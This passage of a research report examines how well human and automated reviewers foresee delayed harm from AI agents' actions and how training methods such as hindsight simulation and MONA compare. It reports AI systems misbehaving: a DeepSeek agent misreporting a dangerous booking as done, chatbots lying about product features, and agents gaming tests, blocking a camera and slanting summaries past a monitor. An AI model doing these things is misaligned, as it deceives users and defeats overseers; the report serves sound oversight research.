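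Zhou and colleagues used these tasks mainly to test AI agents, but also asked people to judge some of the tasks. When people saw single pages, they flagged 2 of 144 from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Two people who judged whole tasks declined to carry out the harmful ones in all 144 judgements and went ahead with the harmless ones in 71 of 72. In half of the harmful cases, an email stated the danger outright, which made the decision easier. The participants were also judging tasks for a study, with no other work waiting.

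The contrast suggests that people easily put the facts together once they have them. A reviewer asked for approval on the final booking page would be in the same position as the people who saw single pages. The reviewer would see a routine booking for Mei and have no reason to refuse it unless they already knew she was pregnant.

The agent may not supply the missing fact either. One DeepSeek model often wrote in its reasoning that the booking was dangerous, then confirmed it and told the user only that the task was done. Five configurations of proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much safer, carrying out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of them also left more than a third of the harmless tasks unfinished. The number of harmful actions a reviewer has to catch therefore depends heavily on the agent.

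As with the spa booking, the relevant information about the old-orders deletion is split across two screens, with the command on one and the schedule of nightly jobs on the other.

### Which of these studies test projection?

Most of the studies test whether people recognise that something they are shown is wrong. None tests whether people can foresee that a harmless-looking action will lead to harm several steps later.

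| Study | What people judged | Ability it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One clearly dangerous command | Recognition |
| Tang and colleagues | A recording of an agent using a website | Recognition |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A finished answer and a record of the steps | Finding errors in past work |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | Finding errors, with some mental simulation |
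| Zhou and colleagues | Single pages or whole tasks | Combining facts to foresee one consequence |
| He | A plan, then its execution | Judging a plan of several steps |

He's experiment is the closest in form because its plans had several steps. But it measured people's trust and how well they and the agent did the task together, not whether people foresaw a harm that appeared only later. In the refund task, programmers had to mentally simulate what the code would do in an untested case. They could check their predictions by running the code immediately, but nobody can test a permanent deletion that way on the only copy of the data.

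We therefore can't use the 13.6% catch rate as an estimate for the old-orders case. It could be too high, because the danger in Anthropic's test was clear from the command. It could also be too low for a database engineer who knows the nightly jobs and would have to spend a weekend repairing the damage.

Anthropic's experiment also does not show how many of the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command had read it. If most had read it and thought it was safe, a prompt that explained the consequences might have changed their minds, but it would have made little difference if most had approved the command without reading it, because they would not have read the explanation either.

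## What helps a reviewer see further?

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still fail to foresee its consequences. Designers can show or teach the reviewer more about those consequences, or change the task so that there is less to predict. Some of these aids change people's confidence without improving their accuracy. For instance, the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built made people more confident in wrong answers but no better at catching them.

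### Displays that show the predicted path

A predictor display shows where a system is heading as well as where it is. A computer runs a model of the system forward from its present state and draws the result, so the person only has to read the projection. Submarines respond slowly to their controls, so a helmsman who waits until the boat reaches the right depth before levelling off will overshoot. If the screen shows the path ahead, the helmsman can start levelling off when the end of the path reaches the right depth.

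Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive displays for a process-control schematic interface*, had 50 people run a simulated mixing process. One group had no predictive display, and four had predictive displays with different amounts of detail. More detail generally helped these participants, who didn't do this work for a living, control the process, though an intermediate amount gave the best results overall.

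A wrong prediction can leave people worse off than no prediction, as it did for the air traffic controllers whose aid got a conflict wrong. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined 20 studies of aids that diagnose problems. They estimated that people do worse with such an aid than without it if it is right less than about 70% of the time. If the same threshold applied to predictions, a display with a 95% chance of predicting each step correctly would reach it after seven steps, when its chance of being right about all of them is about 70% (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

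People can also misread a display that shows how uncertain a prediction is. Weather forecasters often draw a hurricane's likely path as a cone that widens as the storm's position becomes harder to predict. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people who saw a cone were more likely to think the storm itself was growing. People who saw a set of possible tracks expected more damage to an oil rig if one of the lines happened to cross it.

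For the old customer orders, a predictor display could list the jobs and reports that depend on the table. The reviewer could then read what the deletion would affect instead of having to predict it, but only if the list included the nightly job. A reviewer might take an incomplete list as proof that the deletion was safe.

### Practising on a simulator

A simulator can shorten the wait between a decision and its result. A reviewer could approve a deletion, skip to the end of the month and see the finance report fail, within a few minutes. Simulators help people learn practical skills. Cook and colleagues (2011) combined 609 studies of simulation in medical training and found that, compared with no training, it led to large gains in skill and moderate benefits for patients.

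The results are less encouraging for systems with delays. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Paich and Sterman had people repeatedly manage a simulated company's new product. Participants' average results improved, but strong feedback effects in the market hurt their performance as much after practice as before. They found decisions that worked better without understanding why the market boomed and collapsed.

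Watching someone skilled may teach more than seeing one's own results. Gonzalez (2005) compared several kinds of help for people running a simulated water system. Those who watched a skilled operator's decisions did better, and the benefit lasted after the help stopped. A simulator for reviewers might therefore work better if it also showed an experienced engineer tracing what depends on a table.

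### An AI tutor for planning

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) taught people how to plan by commenting on what they looked at before they decided. Players moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting hidden rewards. They could pay $1 to reveal any one of them. Rewards ranged from −4 to +4 at the first step and from −48 to +48 at the last, so the best strategy was to look at the end points first. A player who found a +48 should head for it without checking anything else.

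The researchers used an AI method to calculate how useful each click was. After a poor click, the tutor made the player wait and highlighted a better one. Another group learned only which move they should have made, and a third group practised without feedback. In the scores below, a random route would earn 0, and 100 is roughly the best possible.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
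|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step game, a day after training | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The tutor improved people's choices, and the benefit carried over to a longer game and lasted at least a day. The benefit was smaller in the road-trip task, in which people looked up hotel prices and had to finish in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those final cities, so it was again best to check the end of the route first. People trained by the tutor did so on 46% of trips, compared with 39% in each of the other two groups. They also scored slightly higher than people who had received feedback on their moves, but that difference could be due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer outside an experiment, where nothing suggests that two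 tasks are related.

In another experiment, people kept looking at the end first in a game where this strategy wasn't especially effective. They had learned the habit without learning to tell when it was worthwhile.

The habit could still suit a reviewer, because the worst harms often come late. Working backwards from a failed finance report to the tables it needs would reveal the problem with deleting the old orders. But the players could see where all the end points were, whereas a reviewer has to think of the finance report first. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes a later tutor for problems in which people can see only part of the situation, which is closer to a reviewer's position.

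### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed, and each member writes down reasons why. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein supports the method by citing a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that this misreports the experiment. Participants gave about 30% more reasons, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good.

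Later experiments do show that premortems lower confidence. Jason Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons. Lower confidence is more accurate only if the plan was worse than the students thought, so the premortem may have corrected their judgment or made them too pessimistic.

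Jason Collins also describes a study by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) that gives better evidence on accuracy. They gave 101 programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan based on a real project to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes. Some teams did a premortem and others brainstormed. Experts scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and were more likely to name the serious problems that the real project had missed.

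Finding risks doesn't necessarily lead people to act on them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, which listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many worried that their game was too complex, but few simplified it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people made predictions about sports or pursued their own goals. The premortem reduced their confidence, but they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

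A reviewer has less reason to make excuses for someone else's plan, and can simply refuse it. Before approving the deletion, they could imagine that it has turned out to be a disaster by next quarter. Imagining this might lead them to think of the people who use old orders, but they can't discover that way that the nightly job exists.

### Starting from past cases

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds the spread of their results and places the new project within it. Kahneman described a team whose members all expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years, and this team went on to take eight.

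Suppose an agent estimates that moving a company's customer records will take six weeks. Ten earlier moves took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.0 times as long as planned. The median is 1.4, which gives a forecast of 8.4 weeks. Eight of the ten took no more than 1.8 times as long as planned, so a reviewer who wants about an 80% chance of meeting the date would allow 10.8 weeks.

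Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on data from real projects. It forecast cost and duration more accurately than two standard techniques, one based on simulating the project and the other on its progress so far. The method can still fail if the past cases are poor matches. An accurate record of earlier moves could mislead a reviewer if they all involved small databases. Past cases also show how likely failure is, but they don't show which step will fail, so they would help a reviewer more with setting a deadline than with finding the nightly job.

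Using their records better may improve firms' forecasts only a little. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from over 6,000 firms and found them very inaccurate. In randomised trials, helping firms use their data and paying them more for accuracy improved the forecasts modestly.

### Training forecasters

Short training can slightly improve forecasts of distant events. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments. Forecasters with less than an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

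Other training has a clearer effect on confidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed about 2,000 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as the test of such training. People are well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

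Good calibration, like a low Brier score, doesn't necessarily show skill. A reviewer who gives every request the average chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones to refuse. A company that trains its reviewers should therefore also check whether they give harmful requests higher probabilities of harm than harmless ones.

### Whole plans and fewer prompts

Reviewing a whole plan lets a person see how its steps affect one another, which is hard when they arrive as separate prompts. A reviewer who sees "delete the old orders" next to "rebuild the sales summary" is more likely to notice the conflict. But plans leave out decisions that the agent makes later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points that nobody can predict during planning, and they expect that asking users about each one would burden them too much.

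Researchers could test whether plans help people foresee harm by putting the same delayed harm in a plan and in a series of prompts, then comparing how often reviewers catch it.

Showing reviewers fewer harmless prompts might help them catch harmful ones, because people miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the same miss rates applied to a reviewer who answered 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, the reviewer would miss about three of the harmful ones. If a filter first removed 980 harmless prompts, ten of the remaining 20 would be harmful, and the reviewer would miss about one. The gain would disappear if the filter also removed three harmful prompts by mistake.

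Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that this effect mostly disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests many of the misses were hasty responses. But Wolfe and colleagues found that people kept missing rare targets in images more like luggage scans, even when they could correct themselves. All these experiments test recognition, so fewer prompts may give a reviewer more time to think without helping them think further ahead.

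A company also has to decide which prompts to keep. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a framework rather than an experiment, recommends stronger checks when the stakes are high, when an action is hard to undo, and when the agent has wide powers, such as choosing its own tools. It lists deleting data as irreversible, so a company that followed it would still check the deletion of old orders.

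### Trying the action first

A trial run lets a reviewer observe some consequences instead of predicting them. The agent could delete the old orders from a copy of the database, run the nightly job there and produce the month-end report. The report would fail within minutes, before anyone had lost any data.

Experience with software suggests this is worth the trouble. Kohavi, Crook and Longbotham (2009) reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested on users improved the measure they were meant to improve. The people who proposed them presumably expected them all to work. Because the tests were meant to improve products rather than find hidden harm, the figure can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer would be wrong.

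Someone still has to choose what to test. A trial that deletes the rows and checks only for free space will succeed even if the deletion breaks something else. Most of the programmers who missed silent errors in an agent's code had tested something, but often not what would have exposed the error. A test copy may also lack the connections that cause the harm, and some actions, such as emailing customers, have no safe equivalent.

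When an action is reversible, the reviewer doesn't have to know in advance what might go wrong. The agent could move the old orders to cheap storage for 60 days instead of deleting them. The finance report would still fail at the end of the month, but the company could restore the orders and run it again. The waiting period has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. Seven days would be enough to catch a problem with the nightly job but not with a monthly report. Somebody also has to notice the failure and connect it with the removal of the orders.

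### Automated review

A second AI system can also judge the agent's requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can change certain files and run commands. By default, it needs the user's permission to do anything outside the sandbox.

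OpenAI argues that frequent requests for permission make users less safe. Some users switch to a mode with no restrictions. Others write rules that allow too much. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python". Users also approve commands they don't fully understand, because they are tired or lack expertise.

With automated review, a separate AI agent considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

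- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review
- 713 went outside it with the automated reviewer's approval
- 7 were refused, after which Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3

A user approving actions by hand would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. Those three were probably also better chosen, since they are the cases where a person's judgement is most likely to matter. But the example doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, or whether the seven refusals were right.

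OpenAI measured safety mainly with artificial test cases, because real use contains few dangerous ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by certain kinds of malicious instructions planted in what the agent read. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted commands, while people refused 13.6%.

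Even a reviewer with a high catch rate will miss some harmful actions when there are enough to review. If a company's agents take a million actions in the same proportions, the reviewer will see 72,000 of them. If one in 1,000 of those is harmful and the reviewer catches 90.3% of the harmful ones, about seven will go ahead.

OpenAI says the system doesn't guarantee security, and its testers found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands. The system also doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. The old-orders deletion could also escape review if the database were inside the sandbox.

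### How far ahead do language models look?

The test cases don't show whether an automated reviewer can foresee harm several steps away. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how far language models look ahead in four-in-a-row. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used another model to turn that text into a decision tree of the moves considered by the model playing the game.

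They had 27 models play one another but could analyse only the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. These were versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and Llama, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at two settings. They excluded GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok because their makers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The models' average depths ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. Earlier research put people at four to six plies in the same game.

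The comparison is rough because researchers estimated people's planning depth from their moves and the models' depth from their written traces. A model may evaluate positions without writing them down, so its true depth could be greater than estimated.

The models also made little use of the deeper search they did write down. For every model with enough data, a formula based only on the position after the model's next move predicted its choice better than one based on the whole tree. Chen and colleagues then edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When the researchers put back only the text about that move and its immediate effects, the choice differed from the original in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

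These results come from one board game and from models that developers have since improved on, and they don't include the model OpenAI uses as its reviewer. An automated reviewer may need less foresight than a game player if it can look up which jobs read from a table. But a company shouldn't assume that a reviewer has taken a danger into account just because the reviewer's reasoning mentions it. The DeepSeek model that confirmed the spa booking had often noted the danger first.

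## Should an AI be trained on what people foresee or on what then happens?

Developers train AI agents on human ratings, so people's judgement shapes an agent before any reviewer sees its requests. Someone who rates an answer before anyone acts on it has to foresee its consequences, much as a reviewer does. When raters foresee them badly, one group of researchers would show them the consequences before they rate, while another argues that ratings should never depend on the consequences.

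### How ratings train a model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing pairs of a model's answers and saying which they prefer. Developers then build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, and adjust it until the scores reproduce people's choices. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

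If 73% of people prefer A, A's score has to be about one point higher than B's. Finally, the developers train the model to give answers that score highly.

Nothing in this process checks whether people preferred the right answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot has information on three televisions. Two have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. The third costs $1,010, and its resolution is not specified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the simulated customer that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it.

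A customer who rates the service at that point will probably be pleased. The rating is a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, based only on what the chatbot has said. Since training rewards anything that raises ratings, a chatbot can earn high ratings by raising false hopes.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing an answer. In simplified notation:

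foresight value = Σ b(s | z) U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) U(s, z)

Here z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) is how well things will turn out for that customer if the true state of the world is s. Both sums run over the possible states. The foresight value weights each state by b(s | z), the probability the customer gives it. The hindsight value instead uses P(s | w), the probability given by a world model, which is a program that predicts what will happen from its own information w. The customer's beliefs still affect what they buy, but they don't affect the prediction of whether the television has 8K resolution, as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

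In the study, a purchase scores −1 if it lacks the required feature, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price that would have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. If the chatbot's claim makes the customer 90% sure that the $1,010 television has 8K resolution, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the world model's probability is 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. A more convincing claim would raise the foresight value without changing the hindsight value.

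In hindsight simulation, the customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, the world model simulates the result, and the evaluator gives a rating only after that. Developers train on these ratings in the usual way.

The training feedback in this study came from language models rather than people. One large model played the customer, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes, while two smaller models served as chatbots. After training on immediate ratings, one shopping chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, far worse than buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, it did so less accurately, but utility was still 0.12.

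Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained chatbots. Each of ten scenarios had 20 participants, half using a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

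| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with their true utility. But participants could learn about the products' features only from the chatbot, whereas a real shopper could look up the specifications. The study therefore measures how far people trust a claim they can't check, more than how well they can predict a chain of events.

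It is also unclear how well a language model can stand in for human raters. In a separate test with 30 people per scenario, the model's preferences matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, but a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

### What hindsight can miss

An evaluator who sees only the result of the chosen option can still miss a bad recommendation. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $950 model and didn't mention a $770 model that also had them. The customer got adjustable racks and couldn't tell that they had overpaid.

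The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, under a standard model of how people choose, hindsight ratings approach the ideal ones as the simulation gets longer. Suppose each day's consequences count 95% as much as those of the day before. A simulation that stops a week after the decision leaves out about 66% of the total weight (0.95⁸), and one that stops after 30 days leaves out about 20% (0.95³¹). A week-long simulation of deleting the old customer orders would end before the finance report failed.

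Outcome bias can also distort ratings given after the event, but over thousands of simulated outcomes, good and bad luck should largely cancel out.

### Rewarding what an overseer expects to be useful

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training agents on people's foresight and keeping outcomes out of the ratings. Their method develops Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action they expected a person to rate most highly after long thought.

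Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The immediate reward r is the same in both methods. The overseer is the person or program that rates the agent during training. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what the action led to.

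The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its developers would not want. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. The rewards might look like this:

| | Careful tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's rating of the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
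| Later reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.69 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces the agent's choice of tests based on the total reward, which includes the reward for later passing them, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA reinforces that choice based only on the overseer's rating, so the agent learns to write careful tests as long as the overseer rates them higher. The overseer doesn't need to suspect that the agent might write trivial tests to get more reward.

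Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with one of Google's Gemini models as the agent. A second model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the experiment, MONA produced lower measured rewards but much better programs, as measured by tests the agent never saw.

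In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent could collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed results that the original researchers had released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

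The approval in that experiment was calculated from the best legitimate way to do the task, so it was far more accurate than any person's forecast would be. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it, the agent did the task less reliably. Counting rewards a few more steps ahead during training could compensate for this. Even with large errors, some number of steps let the agent perform well without cheating, but counting rewards too far ahead brought the cheating back. The safe number was larger when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. Developers of a real agent won't know in advance how many steps a scheme would take, so they would have to choose the number cautiously.

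### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval reflects results. An agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and finances predicted it 70% of the time.

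With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe English applicants more doubtfully than Welsh applicants with the same finances, and to base its decisions on that tone. A monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality almost never flagged any. With MONA, the agent performed about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. They gave each summary to a separate model that was no longer learning and used the result of that model's decision as the summary's approval. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, because this helped the other model reach the rewarded decision. Training the agent one step at a time did not prevent the problem once approval depended on an outcome.

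Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a way that hindsight feedback can fail. The parallel with the shopping study is loose, because an agent with database access can change the facts its evaluator relies on, whereas a chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. Suppose an agent deletes the old orders and fills the gap in the sales summary with invented figures. An evaluator who sees only that the finance report ran may give a high rating. With MONA, the overseer would rate inventing the figures as a separate step and probably object.

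Hindsight works better for the original deletion. An overseer who doesn't know about the nightly job will approve the deletion, and MONA will train the agent to make similar ones. A simulation run to the end of the month would reveal the mistake. MONA discourages schemes whose steps the overseer would not endorse, but it can't correct an honest error in the overseer's forecast.

MONA does not remove the incentive that worries Liang and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still gain by making a human rater think its current action will turn out well. They classify this as single-step reward hacking and would address it with other methods, such as tools that help people judge individual actions. They expect MONA combined with such methods to be safer than hindsight feedback for future AI systems with superhuman abilities, but neither group has compared the two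 approaches on the same task.

The choice is also not strictly between foresight and hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Leaves out useful actions whose point the overseer can't see |
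| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high score without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and sees the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a scheme |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent may learn any scheme that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The same incentives as ordinary training |

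Hindsight simulation most resembles the method in which the overseer finishes the task in a simulation, because a customer acts on the chatbot's advice before anyone rates it. Asking a better forecaster has a drawback that matters for any attempt to extend people's foresight with AI. The forecaster could correctly predict that a slanted loan summary will earn a high reward, and the overseer would then approve it without knowing why it earns that reward. The ranking is based mostly on reasoning, and Farquhar and colleagues leave others to test it in realistic settings.

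### Follow-up work

Heath began to test it by replacing the ideal approval in the camera task with approval from simple programs trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails so often has few chances to cheat. Heath's training runs were also at least 300 times shorter than the originals, and most settings had only one run.

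Other researchers are using hindsight to make agents more capable. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scores an agent's recorded action a second time after seeing what happened next, for example that the agent picked up the apple it had reached for. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) uses a "hindsight teacher" that reassesses each action using the task and the feedback that followed. Both methods use models rather than human raters, so they don't test whether hindsight corrects people's misled forecasts. Feedback that arrives right after an action would also come too early to reveal the failed finance report.

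### How much an overseer can judge

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may make agents less capable. Their example is a move that the Go-playing AI system AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible plan if approval were perfectly accurate, so how much performance it loses depends on how well the overseer can foresee the consequences of an action.

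In 2025, MONA's designers did not recommend it for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They expect monitoring to become less reliable as agents grow more capable. For example, an agent trained against a scanner for malicious code might learn to compress such code so that the scanner misses it.

Developers who use MONA also have to decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in it. Deleting the old orders fails both tests even though it takes only one command, because it is permanent and its harm appears weeks later. If the agent first moved the orders elsewhere, as a separate step, the finance report would fail while they could still be restored, and the overseer could take that into account when judging the deletion.

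Overseers can spend much longer on a rating than a reviewer can on an approval prompt, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the rating. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a single rating could draw on a whole research project. Everyday approvals would be a much worse source of ratings. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, so training an agent on their answers would usually reward it for proposing that command.

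Neither Liang's group nor Farquhar's measured how many steps ahead a human overseer can foresee. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with one of MONA's developers, describes MONA's standard as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good", but in the experiments approval came from language models or a calculation. If overseers look only one step ahead, as people did in unfamiliar board games, agents trained with MONA would mostly learn plans whose benefits are obvious almost immediately.

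## Can a human reviewer serve as the final check?

Even a carefully trained agent will sometimes propose something harmful, and a human reviewer may be the last person who can stop the action before it takes effect. Lawmakers often rely on such a reviewer. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require some human involvement in decisions made with AI. The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what the reviewer must be able to do.

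### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III), and systems that are part of products already subject to EU safety rules (Annex I). An agent that frees up a company's storage probably belongs to neither group, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the deletion of the old customer orders. It still shows what lawmakers expect from human oversight.

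The left column below summarises the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article does not mention a reviewer's foresight, so the right column is an interpretation.

| Duty | Does it depend on the overseer's foresight? |
|---|---|
| 14(1): people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Yes, if effective oversight means preventing harm |
| 14(2): oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes, because prevention means acting before the harm appears |
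| 14(3): safeguards match the system's risks, autonomy and context | Mostly on the foresight of the provider, who builds the safeguards or specifies them for the organisation using the system |
| 14(4)(a): overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Partly, since some anomalies are visible at once and others matter only for what happens next |
| 14(4)(b): overseers can remain aware of automation bias | No |
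| 14(4)(c): overseers can interpret the output correctly | Only when the output is about the future |
| 14(4)(d): overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, except that reversing can sometimes wait until a harm appears |
| 14(4)(e): overseers can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Yes, because they have to know when to stop it |
| 14(5): two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | No, this is recognition |

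The two-person rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat it as disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

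Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but finding out whether the overseer would press it in time would require an experiment.

The duty on automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that a requirement to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act doesn't adequately address how design and context cause it. A reviewer who knows about the bias can still have too many prompts to check each one carefully.

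### The case against relying on a reviewer

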